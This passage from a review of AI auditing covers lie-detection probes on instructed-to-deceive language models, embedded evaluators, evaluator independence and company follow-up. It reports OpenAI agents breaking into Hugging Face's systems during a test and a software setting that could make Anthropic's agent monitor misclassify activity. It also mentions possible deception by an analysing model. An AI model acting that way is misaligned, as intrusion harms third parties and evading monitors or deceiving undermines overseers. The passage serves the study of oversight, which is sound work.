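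| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

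This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor could estimate it from the outputs alone, even without a probe. If a classifier outputs yes about half the time in each group, 50 queries per group give a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 queries per group, it falls to 1 point.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

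A probe given only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

The task's design partly caused the failure at the lowest level, because the researchers chose substitute inputs that would produce plausible false answers. The failure still shows a weakness of relying on released outputs. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could rerun the query and compare the answers, without needing a probe.

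### Detecting lies in language models

Only the third task used large language models (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

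Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

Full access could add much more on Mistral than on Gemma, because probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, extra data could also make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

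These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where models chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because they learned details specific to the original setting. An auditor whose probe detects known kinds of lie very well could therefore still miss a kind that nobody had thought to include.

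The study is good evidence that the right level of access depends on the question, but weaker evidence about how much access a particular audit needs. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the third used staged lies by open-weight models. The researchers also knew the true answers for hundreds of classifiers or thousands of transcripts, and an outside auditor rarely has that information. The study uses "data" to mean queries, so even its fairness result doesn't show that published test items can replace access to the model.

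### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 the debate moved from model access to company access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. They would usually work in the developer's offices, where they could examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. Inspectors already do this in nuclear power and banking.

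In the first trial, in March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing one software setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. Released test data would not have revealed this, because the fault was in Anthropic's software and not in the model's answers.

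The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions.

They also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way to manage its legal and reputational risks. These clauses would largely defeat the purpose, since the public might see only the assessments that went well.

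On 18 September 2026 a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No frontier AI company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings.
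2. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. Companies may make only time-limited redactions to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
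5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, and not a replacement for them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an example of such terms in unusual detail. It covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They investigated seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had chosen. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

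The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. Few volunteers could have afforded a similar analysis, even if OpenAI had published all the data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, but readers cannot check this. OpenAI's right to redact was much broader than the one in the Forum's letter, which appeared three weeks later.

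The visits still produced evidence that an outsider could not have obtained. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI eventually gave them about 1,300. To check this larger set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

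Most of the transcripts were too long to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the agents' work and says it can't rule out deliberate deception, although it noticed none. Releasing the transcripts would have let others check the analysis, but OpenAI considered some of the material in them secret.

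### How independent are the evaluators?

One doubt about embedding evaluators is that an evaluator who sees everything but can publish little gives the public almost nothing to check. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up this doubt. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

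Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately sought significant control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). In public, Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

The companies reasonably fear that evaluators, who may work at several AI companies, will carry trade secrets to rivals. But another Reuters source said that information the companies regard as secret can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risks. A redaction that protects a trade secret can therefore also hide a safety problem.

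Critics also object to the evaluators' connections. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. The chief executive of one member, for example, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk.

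In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard for independence. He argues that its employment rules miss recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of being invited back.

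These ties don't show that any published finding is wrong, but METR's own report supports the worry about future access. METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it knew a critical report might discourage others from inviting investigators. These considerations affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of entry would do more to reduce this pressure than a rule against payment, which would still let the company decide who comes back.

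Government evaluators aren't automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been informally reporting to a White House office. That could expose the centre to pressure from politicians instead of companies.

### Do companies act on the findings?

An accurate, independent audit can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did after outside evaluations. It drew 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

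They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

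A company may fix a fault without announcing it, or credit its own tests, so the 86% doesn't measure the share of findings that companies ignored. But outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, and evaluators who want to confirm a fix don't know what to retest. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

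A fairly small group of researchers makes the case for deeper access and stronger follow-up. Stephen Casper, a lead author of the 2024 paper on black-box access, also co-wrote the Belfer study and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and he and Daniel Ho both signed the Forum's letter. This overlap makes agreement among these works less persuasive than agreement among unconnected researchers would be, though it doesn't weaken the measurements.

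### Many outsiders or a few insiders?

Developers can embed only a few people, because each one needs vetting, supervision and a contract. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists four advantages of leaving evaluation open to independent outsiders: many more people can take part, they cover a wider range of subjects, they have no contract with the developer, and they can respond quickly to new problems. For example, a teacher of Basque can find faults that OpenAI's staff would miss, even though OpenAI is unlikely to embed her.

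A simple calculation shows when numbers help. If each of k people has an independent chance q of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 100 outsiders each have an independent 2% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is about 87%, which is better than one embedded evaluator with a 60% chance. But 87% is an overestimate, because people who work from the same public tests tend to look in the same places. And if the fault is in a company's monitoring software, outsiders have no chance of finding it, however many there are.

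Outsiders need permission as well as data. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It recommends a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith. This would be much cheaper than embedding evaluators and would help uncover the faults that many outsiders are good at finding.

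The choice of evaluators also affects which harms get attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. For example, a few organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk may never test whether a model gives poor advice in Tamil.

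Some of what insiders learn could still reach outsiders. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and an oversight body receive the full report, while businesses that use the model receive the findings relevant to them. Combined insights from many evaluations would circulate anonymously. This arrangement would help a hospital choose a model and help researchers spot recurring failures, but nobody could use the anonymous insights to check a claim about a particular model. Checking such a claim would require the evaluator to publish the prompts, answers and scores from at least the tests that reveal no secrets.
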